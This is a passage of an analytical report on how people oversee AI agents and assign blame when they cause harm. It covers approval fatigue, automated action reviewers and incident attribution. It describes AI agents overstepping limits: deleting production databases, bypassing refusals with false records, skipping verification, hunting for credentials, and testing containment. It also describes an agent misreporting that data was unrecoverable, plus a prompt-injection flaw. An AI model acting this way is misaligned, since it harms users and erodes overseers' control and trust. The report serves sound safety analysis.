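In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions and oversight set limits before an agent starts, such as directories it can't touch. These limits help only if they exclude the harmful action. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace. The agent changed other projects too, but it stayed within its permissions, as the refund agent does.

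### Approving one action at a time

Scripts rarely need a person to approve each step, because whoever approved the code has already approved every step in it. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so many products ask the user to approve steps before the agent takes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file.

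This kind of approval assumes that a person can judge an action from a single request. A request to change an order's status to "returned" looks routine unless the clerk remembers that the refund tool just rejected the same order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies such cases, in which a series of permitted actions adds up to something forbidden. Its experiment compares several approval screens. Two of them show the same facts, but one lists the agent's earlier actions by time and the other groups them by their combined consequence.

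In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete, or gain higher privileges.

Usage data from Anthropic suggests that people rarely refuse an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may cover different users, so the rise doesn't necessarily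 mean people became less careful.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands, and someone who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100%. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a researcher has to know which requests they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid professional testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles the complacency seen in laboratory studies of automation.

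The testers were in an unfamiliar environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects might catch more. Anthropic also had a reason to want human approval to look bad, since it was about to make an automated alternative the default. But a 13.6% catch rate is so low that manual approval still looks unreliable unless these factors lowered the rate a great deal.

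Users also avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The automated alternative uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. This model blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended, the reviewing model missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had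 consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The automated reviewer is probably an improvement for most users, but Anthropic warns that someone who already reviews every action carefully may be worse off with it. It also makes decisions that users used to make, so they may see less of what their agent tries to do.

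### Approving actions outside the task

Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they could set rules in advance. Yan also recorded what they did when the agent asked. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 11 were necessary for the errands and 7, such as reading private messages, went beyond them. One group of participants had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on, which included all 7 unrequested ones. The third group set its own rules and saw the actions for which it had chosen "ask".

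| Unrequested action | Approved by the group that saw every action | Approved by the group with an AI reviewer | Approved by the group with its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
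| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Of the three groups, only participants who had set their own rules approved most of the unrequested actions they saw. Across all groups, 386 of 791 unrequested actions (49%) went ahead. Participants explicitly approved 371 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically because a participant had set a rule of "allow".

The third group's approval rate is high partly because people weren't asked about actions they had already ruled out. Those who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, never saw a request to read their messages. This can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions blocked by "never", 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who have set rules feel they have dealt with the risk. It isn't possible to tell from Yan's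 data, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Many travelers would be glad if an assistant called the airport to confirm a flight. Approvals that contradict a person's own earlier answers are better evidence of a problem. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. In the group with its own rules, participants later saw 56 requests to approve unrequested actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and nobody's real bank account was at risk. Still, a company that relies on approval prompts to enforce its managers' preferences should expect some approvals to contradict those preferences.

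### Watching and interrupting

A script often needs no live monitoring beyond an alert that goes off when it stops, because a script that is running normally is following its code. The refund agent also runs normally throughout the kettle complaint, so this alert would not go off. A person would have to watch what the agent does and interrupt it after the refund is rejected and before the status changes.

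In the February study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.

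Anthropic thinks users change their strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This change could be sensible, because a developer who approves by reflex after the fiftieth prompt adds little protection and might do more good by watching the agent's overall direction instead. Users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

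The interruptions may have explanations other than careful oversight. An agent that doesn't stop for approval gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, and a new user who refuses a request at the approval prompt isn't counted as interrupting. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

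Users who interrupt 9% of turns let the agent finish the other 91%. That could be too many, depending on what happened in those turns. To show that experienced users supervise well, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful actions those users stopped in time.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. More often, they waited until the agent had finished and then told it what to correct. That works well for code, because developers keep earlier versions and can restore them. The kettle refund is harder to correct afterwards, because the clerk has to ask the customer to send back 15 euros.

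Many people also seem to adjust their attention to the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay closer attention to important or risky work, and 31.8% said they watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable. The survey also found that 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 40.2% let them run with little monitoring. These last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people do both.

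Close supervision also seems to be harder on complex tasks, where it might matter more. Anthropic estimated that, on its public interface, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People may care just as much about complex tasks, but a task with hundreds of steps takes much longer to supervise step by step, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

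Users can also follow an agent's written reasoning, which might reveal that the refund agent plans to change the status, if someone reads it in time. But 42.1% of the respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skip or shorten this review because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes written reasoning a weaker basis for monitoring.

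### Checking the result

Checking an error log and a few finished cases can catch many of a script's problems, but an agent's behavior varies more from case to case. Suppose a refund agent changes an order's status to get past a refusal in 1% of complaints. A random sample of ten complaints has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of including at least one such case. A sample of 100 has about a 63% chance, and the reviewer still has to recognize the problem.

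A reviewer who checks only whether the agent reached its goal will struggle to recognize it, and would count the kettle refund as a success. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents check an agent's output once it has finished. One interviewee usually lets the agent run because what matters is "the outcome". Another, with three hours to deliver something, would skip reading the code, test whether it works, and ship it.

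Coding agents can also succeed by the wrong means. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent trying to deploy software failed a preliminary check, then tried again with an option that skips verification. In another example, an agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other credentials it could use. If either agent had succeeded, a test of the finished work might have shown nothing wrong.

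Developers can examine exactly what the agent changed, and 73.9% of those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues review the changes manually. A clerk who sees only "complaint resolved" can't do this. Even a full log may not help if the clerk doesn't know which entries matter, since "status changed to returned" also appears in every ordinary return. To detect a false return, someone would have to compare the order with a record the agent can't edit, such as the warehouse's list of received parcels.

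### When workers have good reason to check less

People might check an agent too little even if they understood it perfectly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a mathematical model of a worker who has no biases and knows how often the AI succeeds. The worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to the AI, and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves.

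In a simplified version, a clerk either checks the refund agent's work or doesn't. The clerk gains this much from checking:

gain = error rate × share of errors caught × (cost of an error × chance of fixing it − time to redo the task) − time to check

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. Redoing a refund takes 10 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and an uncaught error causes the clerk trouble worth 60 minutes of work. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, checking is worth the effort:

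0.05 × 0.80 × (60 × 0.90 − 10) − 1 = 0.76 minutes

If the company switches to a better model that gets only 1% wrong, the clerk loses time by checking:

0.01 × 0.80 × (60 × 0.90 − 10) − 1 = −0.65 minutes

The clerk therefore stops checking, but an error may hurt the company much more than it hurts the clerk. If an error loses the company the equivalent of 500 minutes, the same check is worth about 2.5 minutes to the company after subtracting the clerk's time. The clerk therefore checks less than the company would want, despite knowing exactly how reliable the agent is.

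In the model, a better AI can also make results worse. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. The worker loses an average of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units by giving a task to the AI without checking the result. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will therefore hand over any task that takes more than 1.4 units of effort.

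Suppose the task takes 2 units of effort and an earlier AI succeeded only 60% of the time. The worker would have lost 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 units by handing it over, slightly more than the effort saved, so the worker did the task by hand. When the AI improves from 60% to 65%, the worker hands over every such task, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. The institution loses 2.6 units per task, and the worker's saved effort offsets only a small part of that loss. The change is abrupt because in this model a worker gains nothing by handing over only some of the tasks.

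Huang and colleagues show how real data could supply the model's numbers, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without AI. The clinician was completely correct in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, but worked about a third faster with it. The AI alone was correct in 36.8%. This result fits the idea that people give up some accuracy to save time, but it comes from one clinician, and the researchers don't present it as a test of the model. The model covers only one task at a time, so it leaves out fatigue and learning.

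### What the model predicts that misframing does not

Misframing and rational neglect can both lead to an unchecked refund, but different changes at work should matter for each. According to the rational neglect model, two clerks with the same beliefs about the agent will check differently if one is better at spotting errors or has more to lose from mistakes. Rewarding clerks for checking should make them check more, even if they learn nothing new about the agent. If misframing is the problem, telling managers that the agent can change an order's status to get a refund through should affect how they supervise it, even if checking takes as long as before and brings no reward.

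People in Anthropic's test had little to gain by refusing a dangerous command, so approving everything may have been a reasonable way to finish the session. If a bonus for each dangerous command they caught raised the catch rate far above 13.6%, incentives would probably explain much of the result. If the bonus made little difference, many testers may be unable to recognize dangerous commands. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests may be tired, or may have reasonably concluded that the next one is harmless too.

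Misframing and rational neglect can also occur together. Huang and colleagues extend their model to let workers misjudge how often the AI succeeds. Workers who overestimate its success rate over-delegate more often, and the institution loses more. In the refund example, a clerk who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 5% will stop checking, even though checking would be worth the clerk's own time.

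A manager who treats the agent as a script may also be wrong about where errors show up. The manager could know the agent's exact error rate, care about every mistake, and read the error log each morning, but still miss the kettle refund because it isn't in the log. A reward for checking might only make the manager read the same log more often.

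## How organizations assign causes when an agent does harm

When limits, approvals and checks all fail to stop an agent from doing harm, the organization's explanation of what went wrong usually determines what it fixes. The manager who thought of the refund agent as a script asked IT to find a bug. A manager who thought of it as an employee might have rewritten its instructions. Neither fix would have removed the agent's ability to edit order records.

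### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the system ran on, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

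Amazon replied that "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role was the cause, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

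The two accounts also differ on other points. Amazon told Reuters, whose story The Standard carried, that the event was "brief", but it did not give an alternative to the 13-hour figure. It said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon employees also described a second outage involving a different AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told reporters that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". There may therefore have been a second incident that Amazon doesn't count as an AWS outage.

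Amazon's statement doesn't mention the deletion, so the two sides may agree about what Kiro did. Neither side says whether anyone approved it. Kiro asks for authorization by default, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent work "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro was configured not to ask. If an engineer did approve the deletion, "user error" would be a much better description.

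Two months earlier, AWS had a more serious outage, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. According to Engadget, Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. Simple automation can evidently do more damage than an agent, but engineers can find and correct the faulty code, while nobody has reported a bug in Kiro.

### Two counterfactuals

An investigator could test the two explanations by changing one fact at a time and asking whether the outage would still have happened.

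The outage probably wouldn't have happened without Kiro. A script running under the same broad role would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step, and a colleague reading the code could have seen it. An engineer working by hand could also have deleted the environment, perhaps by mistaking it for a test copy, but most engineers who know that customers are using a system would look for another way to fix it.

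If Kiro had done the same job with a role that couldn't delete live environments, AWS would have refused its deletion request. Kiro might then have tried something else, as the refund agent did when the refund tool rejected its request, but this outage would not have happened.

If both answers are right, the broad role and Kiro's choice were each necessary for the outage, which makes both of them what lawyers call "but-for" causes. Amazon is right that access mattered, but that doesn't show that AI's involvement was irrelevant.

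Amazon's argument that the same thing *could* happen with any tool is also weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out how often it would happen. The expected number of wrongly deleted environments is:

deletions = changes × chance of choosing to delete × chance that the account allows it

Take invented numbers for a company that makes 10,000 changes a year through accounts that allow everything. If engineers wrongly choose deletion in 1 of 20,000 changes, the company loses an environment every two years. If an agent chooses it in 1 of 500, the company loses 20 a year:

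10,000 × 0.002 × 1 = 20

In both cases, the accident "could occur" with either one, but it happens 40 times as often with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but the company has not published the rates, and a lack of evidence means little unless the company looked for it.

The formula also shows that a company can reduce the harm either by narrowing account permissions or by changing the model. Permissions that block 95% of the deletions would cut their number from 20 to 1. A model that chooses deletion a fifth as often would cut it to 4, and both changes together would cut it to 0.2. Which change to make first depends on the cost, and an investigator who has named only one cause is unlikely to compare them.

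### How the category selects the cause

Every accident has many necessary causes, and people usually call only one or two of them "the cause". In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tend to pick whatever was abnormal. A house can't burn without oxygen, but nobody blames the oxygen for a house fire. If oxygen got into a factory process that was supposed to exclude it and caused a fire, people would blame the oxygen, because it wasn't supposed to be there.

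People who agree on every fact about an incident can still write different reports, because what seems abnormal in an agent's behavior depends on what they expected of it. Someone who thinks of the agent as a tool expects it to do anything its access allows, so they will see a role with "broader permissions than expected" as what went wrong. Someone who thinks of it as an autonomous system, and expects it to leave live systems intact, will see the agent's decision to delete as the abnormality.

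Organizations that assign different causes would also make different repairs. AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. An organization that also blamed the agent's choice might test the agent on tasks where deletion is a tempting shortcut, or forbid agents to delete live environments regardless of their user's permissions. These last two measures matter most where access can't be narrowed. Some engineers have to delete environments as part of their job, and an agent working with their permissions can do so too.

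Having a colleague check someone's work is an ordinary remedy for user error, so The Decoder seems to go too far in suggesting that the new safeguards are in tension with the claim that this was simply user error. The Stack makes the better criticism that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers production access for agents. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access and not each change, nobody has to review the agent's decision to delete something.

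Kiro's own developers have described a more cautious arrangement for another job. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an agent investigates alarms and recommends an action, and an engineer makes the decision. 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. Requiring a person to approve those other calls would interrupt about 31 of every 1,000. There is no sign that the outage led to this design, but the design shows that narrower access can be practical for some work.

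The Kiro case fits the claim that calling an agent an ordinary tool makes people more likely to attribute harm to the access it was given. But it is weak evidence that anyone at Amazon thought of Kiro that way. Amazon sells Kiro, and according to Engadget its leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use it weekly, so the company has a reason to tell the public that AI wasn't at fault, whatever its engineers believe. Also, if AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the operator, it classified the agent by who was using it, which is different from mistaking it for a script.

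### A deleted sentence in an internal document

A later dispute at Amazon shows how a possible cause can be deleted from the record. In March 2026, the company's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for an internal meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times reported seeing both versions.

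Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

Under the first counterfactual, Amazon would need to establish that the engineer would have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake without the AI tool. If the engineer would instead have noticed that the page was out of date, or asked a colleague, the tool's advice was a necessary cause. Amazon doesn't address this. Its point about the broader impact answers the second counterfactual, since better safeguards would have contained the mistake whoever made it.

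Deleting the sentence that blamed AI tools for a pattern of incidents may have been a cover-up or a correction. If the tools played a part in only one incident, the sentence was wrong and removing it was right. But Amazon's count of one covers the recent incidents, while the document described a longer period. The company's response is also in dispute. Internal documents obtained by CNBC mentioned adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, while Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

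### Replit and PocketOS

In the July 2025 incident mentioned earlier, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent also told Lemkin, incorrectly, that the data couldn't be restored. Much of the public discussion was about the agent's explanation that it had "panicked".

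PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

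Tom's Hardware quotes Crane as blaming "systemic failures" at both the AI and cloud companies. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's "deranged" decision. The agent's work should have affected only a test environment, but its access tokens also worked on live systems. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deleting anything. It also kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, which increased PocketOS's losses but didn't cause the deletion.

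The table applies the two counterfactuals to all three deletions. The answers in the middle columns are inferred from public accounts, and a full log might show that they are wrong.

| Incident | Same access, but a script or a person | Same agent, but narrower access | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | A person might have deleted the environment, but probably would not have | The outage would not have happened in this way | AWS required peer review for production access |
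| Replit | A person told to change nothing would probably have left the database alone | The agent could not have deleted the live data | Replit separated development databases from live ones and added a planning-only mode |
| PocketOS | A person might have made the same request by mistake, but a script written for the test environment would not have | The damage would have stayed in the test environment | Railway widened its policy of delaying deletions and added guardrails |

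In all three cases, the companies mostly changed what an agent could access or how easily someone could undo the damage, even at Replit, where the agent's behavior got most of the attention. This suggests that the category may affect the public explanation more than the repair. The choice of repair also has a practical reason, since Railway can't retrain Anthropic's model but can delay a deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full.

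OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the PocketOS incident quite differently from Crane. It gives the agent's "autonomous decision" as the direct cause of harm. The monitor collects AI incidents, so an entry has to explain what the AI did to qualify. A database of cloud storage failures could have included the same event and named the backups as the cause.

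An agent's access isn't always the obvious cause of harm. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. ASD identified this as specification gaming, the same behavior as the refund agent's false return.

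ASD still recommended that people limit an agent's access and approve its actions, and that developers check their booking systems for vulnerabilities. The user could hardly have narrowed the assistant's permissions in the gym's system, so the second counterfactual depends on a company that had no say in deploying the agent.

### A pause at OpenAI

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained internet access that the company hadn't intended it to have. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

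Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI ended live internet access during frontier model training after a series of incidents. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its strongest models now continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

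Here too, OpenAI could have given an access-control explanation, calling the event a network misconfiguration, and then closed the gap and resumed training the same day. But the company was already treating a model's behavior as worth investigating in its own right. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, includes guidelines for investigating "misalignment incidents", cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

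OpenAI had also handled an earlier problem this way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it made new tests from those failures, trained the model to behave better, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. These measures address both counterfactuals because they changed the model's tendencies and what it could do unnoticed.

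Comparing OpenAI with Amazon doesn't isolate the effect of how each company categorized its agent, because the companies differ in other ways. OpenAI trains its own models, so it can change their behavior more easily than most companies can, and its incident involved its most capable systems rather than a billing dashboard. OpenAI may also benefit when people see it as careful, just as Amazon benefits when people see Kiro as safe. Even so, OpenAI's most visible repair was to restrict access by disconnecting the training from the internet.

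### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blaming harm on "user error" can be unfair to the user. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people often blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

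One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working from misleading information.

The engineer in the Kiro outage could be in a similar position. Amazon said the role had broader permissions than expected, which suggests the engineer may not have known what Kiro could do with it. Somebody else may have configured the role, and the company's leaders had pushed employees to use the tool. But the engineer may have switched off the approval prompts knowing the risk. Amazon hasn't said who made which decision, so "user error" could refer to the engineer, an administrator or both. There is no public evidence that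 Amazon punished anyone.

A person can be responsible for an agent's damage without being a crumple zone. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live systems while using Claude Code. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the live systems as duplicates it could safely delete. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Some of the blame is fair because he had chosen this arrangement and could have changed it.

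A human approval step can create a crumple zone even when the organization adds it for safety. Suppose the appliance company requires a clerk to approve each of the refund agent's 400 daily actions, and the clerk approves a false return that looks like any other. Because the clerk's name is now in the log, the company could discipline the clerk and consider the matter closed, even though the clerk had about a minute per action and no access to the warehouse's records.

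To judge whether the person who approved an agent's action was at fault, an investigator can ask what that person knew, what they could have done, and how much time they had. If a careful replacement would have approved the same action, blaming that person won't prevent the next incident.

### When the agent takes the blame

The opposite error is to blame the agent and excuse the organization that deployed it. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers in a minority of firms shifted some accountability from themselves to the AI when it was described as an "AI employee". A company might also find it convenient to tell a customer that the agent acted on its own.

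Air Canada tried a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the same website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. When Moffatt asked for the discount, Air Canada refused and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

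The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked one page of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is only a partial guide to cases about agents, because it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot gave wrong information rather than choosing actions.

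The tribunal reached a sensible result by treating the chatbot as ordinary software. That classification can therefore be useful in a dispute about who pays, even though it can hide an agent's choice in an engineering report. An airline that is fully responsible to its customer for what a chatbot did may still need to find out why the chatbot did it.

California has since turned the principle into a statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

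If the refund agent harmed a customer in California, the appliance company couldn't defend itself under AB 316 by saying that nobody told the agent to change the order. It could argue that its software supplier had delivered the agent with a dangerous default setting, and the supplier could reply that the company had reused an old account with 81 permissions. AB 316 doesn't specify how they should divide the cost. To decide, a court would need much the same evidence that an engineer would need to find the cause.

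AB 316 might make some companies more reluctant to record what their agents choose. A written finding that an agent tends to bypass refusals would not excuse the company under the law, and it could help a later plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable. It is unclear whether companies respond this way, but if they do, that would be a reason to require incident records instead of letting each company decide whether to keep them.

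### What an incident record needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to analyze incidents that leaves room for both causes. They divide the factors behind an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
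- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, misleading information, or more tool access than the task needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent did with its situation. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

In this scheme, Kiro's broad role is a contextual factor and the decision to delete is a cognitive error, so an investigator has to consider both. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes the agent's observable behavior and doesn't imply a human-like mind. In their account, system and contextual factors lead to the cognitive errors that come just before the harm.

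An investigator then needs records to tell these factors apart. Under the recommendations, every incident report would include some information, and developers and deployers would keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. The table applies these recommendations to the kettle refund.

| Question about the kettle refund | Information in the report | Information to keep for investigators |
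|---|---|---|
| Which program changed the status? | A redacted activity log | The full log, with times and identifiers |
| What had the agent read? | Parts of the log that reveal nothing private | Its instructions, the customer's message and the tools' replies |
| What did it try first? | A description of its tools | Every attempted action and error, including the rejected refund |
| What else could it have done? | The actions each tool allows | How the agent got its access and whose credentials it used |
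| Would it do the same again? | The exact model and system version, with non-sensitive settings | The connecting code and the state of the order before the change |

Even the first question can be impossible to answer if a script and an agent share an account. Logs may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If the refund agent altered the kettle order in January and the stock count revealed the problem in April, the provider's copy of the log might be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent makes purchases or financial decisions, which would cover a refund desk.

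With a good record, the company could recreate the situation in a sandbox and run the agent through it many times. If the agent changed the status in 12 of 200 runs, the estimated rate would be 6%, and the company could repeat the runs with narrower permissions or another model. A single rerun would show little because an agent's behavior varies between runs. Even if the agent made no false returns in 200 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. The company would also need to compare the agent with clerks, but it can't rerun them, so that part of the first counterfactual would remain a judgment.

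The agent's written reasoning might show whether it knew that the kettle hadn't come back. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping this reasoning but warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" calls for at least as much caution, because the agent made it after the event.

Public information is rarely enough to determine why an agent caused harm. Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could identify likely factors of all three kinds, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or had recognized this and followed them anyway. Those two failures might need different fixes. Public databases such as the OECD's rely on news articles, so they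 usually lack the logs needed to tell which explanation is right. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent".

To test whether misframing contributed to an incident, an investigator would need to know what the person who granted the access expected the agent to do with it, which isn't on the list by Ezell and colleagues. People remember their expectations poorly after an accident, so the company would have to record them beforehand. On the form for requesting an account, the manager could list the actions they expect the agent to take and what they expect it to do if a tool rejects a request. The investigator could then compare an answer such as "read the order status, send the payment, and stop if there is an error" with the log.

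## Corrections of mistaken categories in aviation, air defence and driving

People in aviation, air defence and driving have expected the wrong things of automated systems for decades. Investigators have often worked out what those people expected and which decisions followed, and manufacturers, armed forces and regulators have then made changes. These cases are useful for comparing efforts to correct what people believe about a system with changes to the system or its rules that make a wrong belief less harmful. They are a poor guide to how often AI agents misbehave, because the systems involved were far more predictable than the refund agent.

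### A new function inside an old one

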